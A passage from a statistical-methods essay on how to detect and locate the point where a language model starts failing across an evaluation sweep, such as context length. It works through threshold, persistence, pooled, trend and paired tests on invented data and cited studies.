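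The next table compares the two errors for five independent runs per checkpoint. In the second column, the failure rate is 5% at every checkpoint. In the third, there is a real onset, because the model never fails at the first four checkpoints and fails 20% of the time at the last four.

| Rule | Sweeps with a false onset | Sweeps that miss the real onset |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate above 10% | 87% | 1% |
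| Wilson lower limit above 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Clopper-Pearson lower limit above 10% | 0.9% | 79% |

The Clopper-Pearson rule almost never produces a false onset, but it misses a failure rate of twice the tolerated level in about four sweeps out of five. Changing the rule only reduces one error by increasing the other. With 20 runs per checkpoint, both errors shrink, and the Wilson rule gives 2% false onsets and 16% missed ones. If only five runs are feasible, the evaluator should choose the rule based on which error is worse. Missed onsets matter more when choosing an operating point, so the Clopper-Pearson rule, though usually the cautious choice, is poorly suited to that purpose.

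Even when a strict rule finds the onset, it tends to place it too late. In the scenario from the table, the Wilson rule detects the change at the first affected checkpoint only 26% of the time. The estimated onset again moves earlier as the sample grows, this time because more runs give the test more power.

Mallik and colleagues found the same drift in simulations of their own method. It calculates a p-value at each dose for the hypothesis that the response is still at baseline. These p-values average about 1/2 below the threshold and fall towards 0 above it, so the method fits a single step from 1/2 down to 0 and takes the step's position as the threshold. In one simulation, the doses ran from 0 to 1 and the response began to rise linearly at a dose of 0.5. The responses were continuous measurements with random noise, not passes and failures. With ten doses and five measurements at each,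 the estimate was too high by 0.2 on average, at about 0.7. With ten measurements per dose, it was too high by 0.16 on average.

This method uses the whole series, but its estimate is still unreliable with only five runs per checkpoint. With 10% as the baseline, it puts the step in the invented data between 40,000 and 50,000 tokens. A variant that doesn't divide by the estimated standard deviation puts it between 60,000 and 70,000. Mallik and colleagues prefer the first version where feasible, but the invented data give no reason to trust either answer.

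Rousselet's simulations show that a method with a small average error can still make large errors in both directions. He simulated brain recordings with a response that began at 160 milliseconds, compared 50 recordings that contained the response with 50 that did not, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of six methods. All six typically placed the onset too late, by 22 to 44 milliseconds. The method with the smallest typical delay also placed it too early in 32% of simulations. Another method had a typical delay of 34 milliseconds but was too early in only 0.3% of simulations, and its estimates varied far less.

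One of the six was a *change-point* method, which searches the whole series for the place where its behaviour shifts. Its estimates were typically 24 milliseconds late, and they were too early in 5.6% of simulations, a better balance than most of the other methods achieved. But Rousselet set the number of changes to two, which assumes there is an effect, and an evaluator running a sweep often doesn't know whether there is one.

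### Spacing and the shape of the curve

The distance between checkpoints limits how precisely an onset can be located, however many runs the evaluator makes. If unlimited runs showed a failure rate of 6% at 40,000 tokens and 14% at 50,000, the rate would have to cross 10% somewhere in between, but the data would not show where. A straight line between the two points puts the crossing at 45,000, but this assumes that the rate rises steadily, which would be wrong for a model that fails suddenly once the text passes some internal limit. Sweeps that double the condition at each step leave larger gaps. In the sequence 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, an onset reported at 128 may lie anywhere between 64 and 128.

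Adding checkpoints narrows the gaps between them but gives a rule that tests each checkpoint separately more chances to err. With five runs per checkpoint and a constant failure rate of 5%, going from eight checkpoints to 16 raises the Wilson rule's false onsets from 17% to 31% of sweeps. Finer spacing helps more when the method combines neighbouring checkpoints. With 80 doses and four measurements at each, Mallik and colleagues' method had a typical error (root mean square) of 14% of the range when it treated each dose separately, and 9% when it first smoothed the curve across neighbouring doses.

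They advise dividing a fixed number of measurements among more doses rather than taking more measurements at each dose. Their results support this only for some curves. With 200 measurements and a response that rises in a straight line, 20 doses with 10 measurements each gave a typical error of 10.8% of the range, compared with 12.4% for 10 doses with 20 measurements each. When the response began to rise very gradually, the 20-dose design had the larger error, 18.5% compared with 16.5%. They also drew the doses at random, which leaves uneven gaps and probably makes extra doses more useful than they would be on a regular grid.

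The steepness of the curve matters at least as much as the number of runs. Near the onset, an error in the failure rate becomes an error in the location when divided by the slope. Suppose the rate rises by one percentage point for every 1,000 tokens. The 13-point standard deviation from five runs then corresponds to roughly 13,000 tokens, and the 3-point standard deviation from a hundred runs to 3,000. If the rate rises ten times more slowly, the two figures become 130,000 and 30,000 tokens, and the first is longer than the entire sweep. (These are rough figures for a single checkpoint, and they treat the curve as straight.)

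A gradual onset is even harder to locate when it is defined as the first departure from a baseline rather than the crossing of a stated level. In another of Mallik and colleagues' simulations, the response rose from the baseline gradually, like a parabola. Even with 50 measurements at each of 100 doses, the estimated threshold was late by an average of 15% of the range, compared with 4% for the straight line. The researchers also report that no method can guarantee a given accuracy for all such curves when their smoothness at the threshold is unknown. A stated level such as 10% is therefore a better target than "where the model starts to degrade".

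Stating a level does not completely remove the difficulty. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) defines the onset as the first time at which a curve has moved a chosen distance from its benchmark, and notes that the change is harder to detect if the curve is flat at that point. The worst case is a curve that rises to the level, just touches it and falls again. *Testing for Stable Intervals in Non-Stationary Time Series* (2026) has to exclude this case for its estimate of a threshold-based onset to be well defined. In a sweep, the failure rate might peak at almost exactly the 10% level at 30,000 tokens, drop to 4%, and rise above 10% for good at 70,000. A very small error in the estimate at 30,000 would then determine whether the reported onset is 30,000 or 70,000.

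Some performance curves change direction. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) varied the context length used during training and found that language-modelling performance improved up to intermediate lengths and declined beyond them. Such a curve can cross the chosen level twice, with acceptable performance only between the crossings. A rule that places the onset at the first unacceptable setting would then pick the shortest length tested and reject the whole range. As Mallik and colleagues point out, a rule based on the last acceptable setting fails on curves that get worse and then recover. In the example with the peak at 30,000 tokens, this rule would miss the peak if the rate there were 25%.

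On a curve like this, looking for a range of acceptable settings makes more sense than looking for a single onset. The stable-intervals paper does this for time series by finding the first stretch of a chosen length in which the curve stays within a tolerance. If the stretch has to be reliable, it tightens the tolerance by more than the estimation error. With five runs per checkpoint and a tolerated rate of 10%, this correction would use up the entire tolerance.

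### Requiring several failures in a row

One stray result can trigger a threshold rule, so many researchers use a *persistence rule*, which requires several adjacent results beyond the threshold. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) recommends this as a remedy for isolated outliers. It works fairly well when the runs in a sweep are independent. With a constant failure rate of 5% and five runs at each of eight checkpoints, the chance of a false onset is 87% if the rule requires only one checkpoint with a failure, 27% if it requires two adjacent ones, and 6% if it requires three.

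Requiring failures at several adjacent checkpoints also raises the risk of missing a real onset. If the model never fails at the first four checkpoints and fails 20% of the time at the last four, a rule that requires failures at three adjacent checkpoints misses the change in 60% of sweeps. In the invented data, this rule puts the onset at 50,000 tokens. A rule that requires five adjacent checkpoints finds no onset in the same data, even though nine of the last 20 runs fail, because there are only four checkpoints from 50,000 to 80,000 tokens.

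These figures assume that chance errors at neighbouring checkpoints are independent. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when errors are not independent. They studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, to find the first of its 48 layers where the activations reveal where a protein binds other molecules. At each layer they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict the binding sites from the activations. They defined the onset as the first layer at which the probe's score exceeded a threshold and stayed above it for several layers.

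To measure the false-positive rate, they generated curves with no real signal by shuffling the labels within each protein and retraining the probe at every layer. They did this 100 times, using the same shuffle across all layers each time so that neighbouring layers remained as similar as in the real data. At each layer, they set the threshold so that about 5% of shuffled scores would exceed it. They then tested each shuffled curve against a threshold computed from the other 99 and counted how often each rule found an onset. The ranges below cover four groups of proteins.

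| Adjacent layers required | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68% to 71% |
| 2 | 22% to 32% |
| 3 | 12% to 17% |
| 4 | 5% to 9% |
| 5 | 4% to 7% |

The rule requiring three layers in a row to exceed their thresholds has two to three times the intended error rate of 5%. If the 48 layers were independent, each with a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold, three in a row would occur in about 0.5% of curves, and five in a row in less than 0.01%. But the layers are correlated. Each block of the model changes the previous block's output only slightly, so a chance excess at one layer usually continues at the next. The same correlation lowers the error rate of the single-layer rule from the 91% expected with independent layers to about 70%, because the chance excesses cluster in fewer curves.

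The errors were larger in artificial data. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues built a series of 65 stages with a weak signal starting at stage 20, and gave neighbouring stages a noise correlation of 0.9. The rule using three adjacent stages put the onset at stage 1, 19 stages too early. With independent noise, the same rule was two stages late. With correlated noise, a rule using five adjacent stages found stage 20 exactly, but the bootstrap interval for that estimate ran from stage 0 to stage 22. They report only one recovered onset for each combination of rule and noise, so the comparison shows that such an error can happen but not how often.

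The number of adjacent results required has to match how long chance fluctuations last. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally (2020), in *Analyzing Event-Related Transients*, found this in simulated recordings of brain activity, where the fluctuations lasted about half a second, or five consecutive data points. With no minimum number of consecutive points, false positives were extremely common at every sample size they tried. Requiring three points made false positives less common but didn't bring them down to the intended rate, while requiring five did bring them down to that rate.

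The figures from the protein model do not apply to an evaluation sweep. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues worked with one model, 48 adjacent layers, and scores that summarize more than a hundred proteins per group. A typical sweep has far fewer checkpoints and only a handful of passes and failures at each. If the evaluator writes new prompts for every checkpoint and makes independent runs, the chance errors are independent too, and requiring three adjacent checkpoints may be enough to control false onsets. Requiring five would be excessive in a sweep with eight checkpoints, since the rule could never detect an onset in the second half.

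The warning about correlation does apply to many sweeps. Evaluators often put the same questions after documents of different lengths, follow one conversation from turn to turn, or test successive saved states from one training run, so a result at one checkpoint may partly repeat the result at the previous one. In an extreme case, the evaluator reuses the same five prompts at all eight checkpoints, and 5% of possible prompts fail at every length. There is a 23% chance that at least one of the five is such a prompt and so fails at every checkpoint. A rule that requires failures at five adjacent checkpoints then has a false-onset rate of 23%, against 0.2% with independent runs, and requiring more adjacent checkpoints doesn't lower it. Before choosing a persistence rule, an evaluator should simulate sweeps with a constant failure rate and the same reuse of prompts, and count how often the rule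 finds an onset.

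## What pooled comparisons and trend tests can establish

A rule applied to a sweep one checkpoint at a time uses only five runs at each step. A *pooled contrast* combines runs from several checkpoints into two groups and compares them, for example the shorter half of the context lengths with the longer half. It cannot locate the onset of failure, but it can show with a modest number of runs that failure becomes more common along the sweep.

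### Fisher's exact test

The standard test for two small groups of passes and failures is *Fisher's exact test*, which Ronald Fisher developed in the 1930s. Suppose the groups contain n₁ and n₂ runs, N in total, and K of the N runs failed. If all runs are independent and share one failure rate p, any particular pattern of K failures and N − K passes has the probability p^K · (1 − p)^(N − K). This is the same for every pattern with K failures. So once K is known, every set of K runs is equally likely to be the set that failed, and there are C(N, K) such sets. To count the sets with k failures in the first group, choose k runs from that group and the other K − k from the second group:

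P(k failures in the first group) = C(n₁, k) · C(n₂, K − k) / C(N, K)

This is the *hypergeometric distribution*. The unknown failure rate has cancelled out, so the test doesn't need an estimate of it. The p-value is the probability that the failures would be divided at least as unevenly as they were.

In the invented sweep, the model fails in none of five runs at 10,000 tokens and in three of five at 80,000. If the token count had no effect, any three of the ten runs would be equally likely to be the failures. There are C(10, 3) = 120 such sets of three, and in C(5, 3) = 10 of them all three runs are at 80,000, a chance of 1 in 12. Three failures at 10,000 and none at 80,000 would be just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 2/12, or 0.17, and the failure rates don't differ significantly even between the two ends of the sweep.

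With five runs in each group, zero failures against four gives p = 0.048, as does one against five. Zero against five gives p = 0.008. The next table shows how many failures the second group needs for p < 0.05 when the first group has none.

| Runs in each group | Failures needed in the second group | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 100 | 6 | 6% |

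The number of failures required hardly changes with group size, so the smallest failure rate that can be distinguished from zero falls quickly as runs are added. If the true failure rates are 5% and 45%, a comparison with five runs per group detects the difference 11% of the time, and one with 20 per group detects it 82% of the time.

### Pooling the two halves of the sweep

The four shorter lengths in the invented sweep have one failure in 20 runs, and the four longer ones have nine in 20. If all 40 runs had the same failure rate, the chance that at most one of the ten failures fell in the shorter half would be

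[C(20, 0) · C(20, 10) + C(20, 1) · C(20, 9)] / C(40, 10) = 3,543,956 / 847,660,528 ≈ 0.0042

Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.008. The Wilson intervals are 1% to 24% for the shorter half and 26% to 66% for the longer half. Combining them by a common method gives an interval of 13 to 61 percentage points for the difference.

So the model fails more often, on average, at 50,000 to 80,000 tokens than at 10,000 to 40,000. The pooled counts say very little about where the increase begins. Here are three hypothetical curves, all with an average failure rate of 5% in the shorter half and 45% in the longer half:

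| Context length (tokens) | Jump in the middle | Gradual rise | Late jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 40,000 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 45% | 30% | 5% |
| 60,000 | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| 70,000 | 45% | 50% | 85% |
| 80,000 | 45% | 60% | 85% |

The failure rate first exceeds 10% at 50,000, 40,000 and 70,000 tokens respectively, and the pooled contrast can hardly tell the curves apart.

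The contrast also does not show that the shorter half is safe. The interval for its failure rate extends to 24%, well above a tolerated rate of 10%, and describes only the average over four lengths. In the gradual curve, that average is 5%, but the model fails 20% of the time at 40,000 tokens, the length the developer wrote into the documentation.

The contrast is a better alarm than the Clopper-Pearson rule, the strictest of the onset rules. At a constant failure rate of 5%, it gives a false alarm in about 0.2% of sweeps, against 0.9% for the Clopper-Pearson rule. When the rate jumps from zero to 20% halfway along the sweep, the contrast still misses the change in 63% of sweeps, against 79%. This test favors the contrast because the split lies exactly where the failure rate changes. If only the last two lengths had a 20% failure rate, the contrast would detect the change in just 3% of sweeps.

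### Choosing the split after seeing the data

An evaluator who has already seen the results will want to split the sweep where the difference looks greatest. There are seven places to do so:

| Split after | Failures before | Failures after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0/5 | 10/35 | 0.31 |
| 20,000 | 0/10 | 10/30 | 0.043 |
| 30,000 | 1/15 | 9/25 | 0.060 |
| 40,000 | 1/20 | 9/20 | 0.0084 |
| 50,000 | 3/25 | 7/15 | 0.024 |
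| 60,000 | 4/30 | 6/10 | 0.0074 |
| 70,000 | 7/35 | 3/5 | 0.089 |

The split after 60,000 tokens has the lowest p-value of the seven tests, but running seven tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of tests. Here it raises 0.0074 to 0.052, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

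Bonferroni is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring splits share most of their runs. A more exact correction repeats the whole search on shuffled data. Of the 847,660,528 ways to place ten failures among the 40 runs, about 12% produce at least one split with p < 0.05, more than twice the nominal 5%. About 2.4% produce a split with p = 0.0074 or lower, so the corrected p-value is 0.024. This is about three times the best split's uncorrected p-value but below 0.05, so there is still evidence that the failure rate changes.

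The split with the lowest p-value should not be read as an estimate of the onset, because the p-values for the splits after 40,000 and 60,000 tokens are nearly equal and their order depends on the version of Fisher's two-sided test. The table uses the most common version, which adds up the probabilities of all divisions that are no more probable than the observed one. Another version, which doubles the one-sided p-value, gives the same 0.0084 for the split after 40,000 tokens but 0.015 for the split after 60,000, so the lowest p-value moves from the later split to the earlier one.

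Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, recommend confidence intervals with equal error limits on both sides because they allow a claim about direction as well as difference. People who run sweeps nearly always want to make such a claim, for example that "failure is more common later". These intervals correspond to the doubled version.

The simplest remedy is to write down the split before the first run. The middle of the sweep is a reasonable default. An evaluator with a planned operating point can instead compare lengths up to that point with lengths beyond it. An uncorrected p-value of 0.008 for the two halves is valid only if the evaluator would have used the same halves whatever the results.

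### Testing for a trend

A split into two groups discards the order of the checkpoints within each group. The *Cochran-Armitage trend test* uses the whole order. It gives each checkpoint i a score tᵢ, usually its position, and asks whether the failures sit at higher scores than chance would put them:

z = Σ tᵢ(xᵢ − nᵢp̄) / √( p̄(1 − p̄) · Σ nᵢ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here xᵢ is the number of failures in nᵢ runs, p̄ is the failure rate over all runs, and t̄ is the average score over all runs.

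In the invented sweep, the scores run from 1 to 8, p̄ is 10/40 and t̄ is 4.5. The scores of the ten failures add up to 3 + 5·2 + 6 + 7·3 + 8·3 = 64. If the failures were scattered at random, their scores would add up to 45 on average, so the numerator is 19. The denominator is √(0.25 · 0.75 · 5 · 42), or about 6.27. So z is about 3.0 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.002.

The trend test provides stronger evidence than the pooled contrast, but partly because it replaces exact probabilities with a normal approximation. If the first four checkpoints are each scored 0 and the last four 1, the trend test compares the same two halves as Fisher's test, yet it gives p = 0.003 where Fisher's test gives 0.008. The approximation is tolerable with 40 runs and ten failures. With only two or three failures in the whole sweep, an evaluator should instead shuffle the failures among the runs and count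 how often the shuffled data produce a z at least as large as the observed one.

The result also depends on how the evaluator scores the checkpoints. Equally spaced scores suit a failure rate that rises in proportion to context length. If the evaluator uses the logarithm of each checkpoint's length, z drops to 2.7 and p rises to 0.006. Both choices are defensible, but the p-value is valid only if the evaluator fixes the scores before the test. Trying several sets of scores and reporting the best one raises the same problem as choosing the best split.

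A trend test does not need to assume that failures increase steadily. If the failure rate is constant and the runs are independent, false positives stay near the nominal rate whatever scores the evaluator chose. The scores determine which kinds of change the test can detect. If the eight counts were 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0, the model would do worst in the middle, but z would be zero. A significant result means failures tend to lie further along the sweep, which is compatible with a smooth rise, a single jump, or a rise with a dip.

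### Fitting a curve that never falls

*Isotonic regression* finds the failure rates that make the observed data most probable, assuming the rate never falls along the sweep. If every checkpoint has the same number of runs, the fit is easy to compute by hand. Whenever a checkpoint has a lower observed rate than the one before it, the analyst replaces both rates with their average, and repeats this until no decreases remain.

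| Context length (tokens) | Observed rate | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 40,000 | 0% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 60,000 | 20% | 30% |
| 70,000 | 60% | 60% |
| 80,000 | 60% | 60% |

In the raw data, the clean result at 40,000 tokens looks misleadingly better than the result at 30,000. The fit estimates a rate of around 10% at both and attributes the difference to noise. Unlike a logistic curve, it does not assume a particular shape for the increase.

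The fitted curve is also easy to overread. It cannot fall, so a rise in it is not evidence that the failure rate rises. If the same counts had come in reverse order, with the model failing most on the shortest documents, the fit would be a flat line at 25% and would hide the improvement. The steps are as sensitive to single runs as any onset rule. One failure at 40,000 tokens instead of none would raise the fit at both 30,000 and 40,000 to 20%, and the first length above a 10% limit would move from 50,000 to 30,000. The 0% at the first two lengths rests on ten runs without a failure, which on their own are compatible with failure rates up to 28%.

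Assuming that the rate never falls as context grows tightens the upper limits, but mostly at short lengths. If the assumption holds, the rate at 10,000 tokens can't be higher than the average over the first four lengths, so the pooled upper limit of 24% applies there too, compared with 43% from five runs without a failure. The assumption doesn't help at 40,000 tokens, because results at shorter lengths can't cap the rate at a longer one. Adding the runs at 50,000 tokens gives two failures in ten and an upper limit of 51%, which is worse than using the five runs alone. The assumption is therefore least useful to someone who wants to operate at the longest context possible. It may also be false, as it was for Grok 4 Fast, whose refusal rate fell as its context grew.

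### Is Fisher's test too cautious?

Statisticians have long complained that Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that it produces fewer false positives than its nominal rate and therefore detects fewer real differences. Its p-values can take only certain values, often far apart. When ten failures fall into two groups of 20, the smallest possible two-sided values are 0.0004, 0.008 and 0.065, so an evaluator who calls everything below 0.05 significant is in effect using a limit of 0.008. With five runs in each group, the false-positive rate never exceeds 2.1%, whatever failure rate the groups share, and it is about 0.05% when that failure rate is 10%.

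There are several replies:

- The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed result. It comes closer to the nominal error rate on average but can exceed it.
- *Barnard's test* does not treat the total number of failures as fixed. For each possible common failure rate, it calculates the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and it reports the highest of these chances.
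- *Boschloo's test* does the same but uses Fisher's p-value to decide which results are more extreme, so it is never less powerful than Fisher's test.

Clinical researchers face the same problem. Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*, found about 2,300 analyses with Fisher's test in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, at least a quarter of all comparisons of this kind. In their own test, a computer chooses which pairs of counts to treat as significant. Each pair adds to both the average power and the false-positive rate, and the computer looks for the set with the most average power that keeps false positives within the limit for every possible failure rate. The test gained up to 35% in power over Fisher's test with the same guarantee. For samples too large for this calculation, they consider mid-p the best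 of the tests without a strict guarantee.

Fay and Hunsberger reach similar advice in a different way. They recommend Fisher's test when speed matters, an exact test of Barnard's type when power matters, and mid-p when a strict guarantee isn't vital. They also show that no method has all the properties users would expect. In one of their examples, five successes in nine trials against seven in seven gives p = 0.0496 with an exact two-sided test. One more trial in the second group makes the result non-significant whether it succeeds (p = 0.051) or fails (p = 0.17). Evaluators who add runs until a result looks stable should expect jumps like these.

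For the invented sweep, the choice of test matters less than the dispute suggests, and more runs help far more than a better test. Mid-p lowers the p-value for the two halves from 0.008 to 0.004, which doesn't change the conclusion. When one checkpoint has no failures in five runs and another has three in five, mid-p gives 0.083 and Boschloo's test gives 0.062, so the difference is still not significant. A one-sided Boschloo test would give 0.031, but an evaluator could use it only after committing in advance to that pair of checkpoints and that direction.

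### When the tasks differ

Pooling treats all the runs in a group as interchangeable, which can mislead when the mix of tasks changes along the sweep. Suppose easy tasks never fail and hard tasks fail 80% of the time, regardless of context length. If the evaluator runs 15 easy and five hard tasks at the short lengths, and five easy and 15 hard tasks at the long lengths, the typical result is four failures in 20 at the short lengths and 12 in 20 at the long lengths. Fisher's test gives p = 0.02 for this difference, even though it has nothing to do with length. The mix can easily change when evaluators fill long contexts with a different kind of document, or when only the harder tasks run long enough to reach the far end of the sweep.

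A *stratified* test makes the comparison separately for each type of task and then combines the results. The usual one is the *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test*. For each type i, let xᵢ be the number of failures in the longer group. The hypergeometric distribution gives the number Eᵢ expected there if length made no difference, and the variance Vᵢ:

z = Σ(xᵢ − Eᵢ) / √ΣVᵢ

In the example, 16 of the 20 hard runs fail and 15 of those 20 are in the longer group, so E is 16 · 15/20 = 12, which equals the observed number. The easy runs contribute nothing because none fail. So z is zero and the apparent effect of length disappears.

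Pooling can also hide which tasks get worse. Nine failures in the longer half might be spread about evenly over four types of task, or two types might fail almost every time and the other two never. A user with only one type of task needs to know how often that type fails. Stratifying by type does not solve this, because the test still adds up the differences across types, so an increase in one can cancel a decrease in another. With five runs of each type, the evaluator can report the counts by type but can't conclude much from them.

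### When the prompts are shared

Fisher's test also assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply when both conditions use the same prompts. *McNemar's test* uses only the prompts whose result changes between the conditions. Let b be the number that pass in the first condition and fail in the second, and c the number that do the opposite. If the condition makes no difference to the overall pass rate, each of these changes is equally likely to go in either direction, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability 1/2.

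Suppose the evaluator runs each of 20 prompts once at a short length and once at a long one, and again gets one failure at the short length and nine at the long one. If the prompt that failed at the short length also fails at the long one, eight prompts broke and none recovered. The two-sided p-value is 2 · (1/2)^8, or 0.008. If that prompt passes at the long length, nine broke and one recovered, and p is 0.021. The totals alone do not determine the p-value, so a report on paired data should give the counts b and c.

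*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the pairing can matter. The paper examines whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run, such as storing its numbers with fewer bits, also make it less accurate. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, repeated 25,282 benchmark questions with the working memory of the conversation stored in 8-bit numbers. 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right, so accuracy dropped by 0.79 percentage points. The paired test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.00002 for this drop, whereas treating the two sets of answers as independent would give about 0.04.

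Flips alone are not a sign of damage. When Kübler and colleagues changed only the hardware or software, or repeated the run unchanged, 1.3% to 2.8% of answers flipped, in roughly equal numbers each way.

A sweep that reuses a few prompts at every length needs more care than a single paired comparison. If the invented sweep used the same five prompts throughout, each half would contain 20 runs but only five prompts. Fisher's test could then overstate the evidence, because it counts repeated failures of one fragile prompt separately, or understate it, because it ignores that comparing each prompt with itself removes differences in difficulty. The safe analysis is to check whether each prompt fails more often in the longer half. Even if all five do, the two-sided p-value is 2 · (1/2)^5, or about 0.06, so five prompts can never reach 0.05 in this analysis, however many lengths the evaluator tests.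 At least six prompts are needed, and 20 prompts at two lengths each are a much better use of 40 runs.

McNemar's test uses only flips, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Removing these left a benchmark about half as large, which kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by a 4-bit version of the model. An evaluator could do the same with a sweep by dropping prompts that always pass or always fail. An increase could then be detected with fewer runs, but the failure rate on the remaining prompts would no longer estimate the failure rate on the inputs that users send.

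### Pooled tests and the largest drop

Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of combining results from several benchmarks, and the comparison also applies to checkpoints. The *pooled test* adds up the flips from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once. The *max drop test* uses the benchmark with the most striking decline and corrects for that selection with simulated data. *Fisher's method*, which is unrelated to his exact test, combines the separate p-values by adding their logarithms.

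The simulations covered one to 20 benchmarks, each with 500 to 10,000 questions, of which 10% flipped. When 52% of the flips were for the worse on every benchmark, the pooled test detected the decline most often. When only one benchmark declined, with 58% of its flips for the worse and the others balanced, the max drop test did best, because the unaffected benchmarks only added noise to the pooled count. Fisher's method ranked between the two in both cases, and all three tests kept false positives at about 5% or below.

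The tests disagree in one of the paper's real cases, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights. The pooled p-value was 0.21, but the max drop p-value was 0.014. The low value came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where 17 flips were for the worse and four for the better. The paper flags a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, so it counts this version as significantly worse. But the paper tests 17 variants, and even if none of them had really got worse, at least one would have a max drop p-value this low about one time in five. The result is a reason to retest the model on more science questions, but it isn't enough on its own to conclude that the model got worse.

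Pooling usually suits a sweep because a model that struggles at 60,000 tokens will probably struggle at 70,000 as well, which resembles the case in which many benchmarks decline together. The max drop test would be better at finding an isolated drop, such as when a model fails only if the relevant passage falls at one depth. However, five runs per checkpoint provide very little data for finding the largest drop. In the invented sweep, the biggest difference between any two checkpoints has p = 0.17 before any correction, while comparing the pooled halves gives p = 0.008. The simulations by Kübler and colleagues used at least 500 questions per benchmark, so they don't show how the max drop test behaves with samples this small.

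### When a test finds no difference

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained two small models to judge in advance whether they could solve a problem. To check that the training had not changed which problems the models could solve, they used Fisher's test to compare 32 attempts at each problem before training with 32 attempts afterwards. They ran the test 4,848 times and interpreted the negative results cautiously.

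With so many tests, about 240 could have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so Yang and colleagues used the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings to 5%. After this correction, 32 changes were significant, all in coding problems. None of the 1,960 comparisons on mathematics problems was significant. Yang and colleagues state that a non-significant comparison does not prove the two success rates equal, because 32 attempts may be too few to detect small changes.

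The test would usually have missed an improvement in solve rate from 50% to 80% on a particular problem. With 32 findings among 4,848 tests, the procedure's cut-off is 0.05 · 32/4,848, or about 0.0003. For a change to count, a model that solved a problem in 16 of 32 attempts before training would have had to solve it in at least 30 or at most 2 of 32 attempts afterwards.

Their pooled result is good evidence for a stronger claim, that training left the overall set of solvable problems almost unchanged. A problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Such labels are unstable, and by their calculation two sets of five attempts by an unchanged model would disagree on 5.4% of problems. After training, 4.5% of the labels had changed on average. With about 500 to 700 problems in each comparison, the confidence intervals rule out an excess of more than two or three percentage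 points over the disagreement expected from an unchanged model. The evidence about any single problem is still weak.

To claim that two failure rates are practically equal, an evaluator has to name the largest difference that would not matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. In the invented sweep, the model passes all five runs at 10,000 tokens and all five at 40,000. Fisher's test gives p = 1, the least significant result possible, but the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from −43 to +43 percentage points.

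## Experiments that report where a model breaks down

Many experiments on language models report a specific breaking point, such as a number of logical steps or a share of the context window. Islam and colleagues lengthened chains of deductions until a model's accuracy fell below 95%. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) looked for the text length at which one model's reading comprehension collapses. *When Refusals Fail* added filler text to the tasks of several agents. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searched failed runs of a coding agent for the step at which the agent lost its chance of success.

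*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of dependent steps in a task and measured how fast success declines. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) compared 14 models with a fixed pass line, using 16 prompt pairs for each score. This design leads to similar problems, although it isn't a sweep.

| Study | What varied | Sample at each setting | Threshold rule | Reported result |
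|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Chain length, or number of irrelevant rules, from 1 to 128 | 20 prompts | First accuracy below 95% | Two of 16 models break on chains, both at 128 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Text length, 5% to 95% of the context window | At least 20 questions per tenth of the window | Median of five methods | Collapse at 43.2% of the window |
| Shen and colleagues | Step in a failed agent run | 8 reruns, up to 32 around the largest drop | Largest drop in a fitted curve | Median position 28% of the way through the run |
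| Messenger | Model | 16 prompt pairs | Score above 3.5 | 8 of 14 models pass on harmful content |
| *When Refusals Fail* | Filler, up to 200,000 tokens for most models | 44 tasks, at least three times each | None | Severe degradation by 100,000 tokens |
| Mittal | Dependent steps, from 2 to 32 | Apparently 15 trials on the agent task | None | Success declines with every doubling |

### A pass line at 95%

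With 20 prompts at each setting, 19 correct answers pass Islam and colleagues' 95% line and 18 count as a breaking point. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 95%, its chance of falling below the line at any one setting is

1 − 0.95^20 − 20 · 0.05 · 0.95^19 ≈ 26%

The sweep tests eight chain lengths, doubling from 1 to 128 steps. Even if the model's true accuracy is the same at every length, its measured accuracy falls below the threshold at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.264)^8, or 91%. In 60% of sweeps, this happens on chains of four steps or fewer.

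| True accuracy at every setting | Below the line at a given setting | Below the line somewhere among eight |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 13% |
| 98% | 6% | 39% |
| 95% | 26% | 91% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 85% | 82% | almost 100% |

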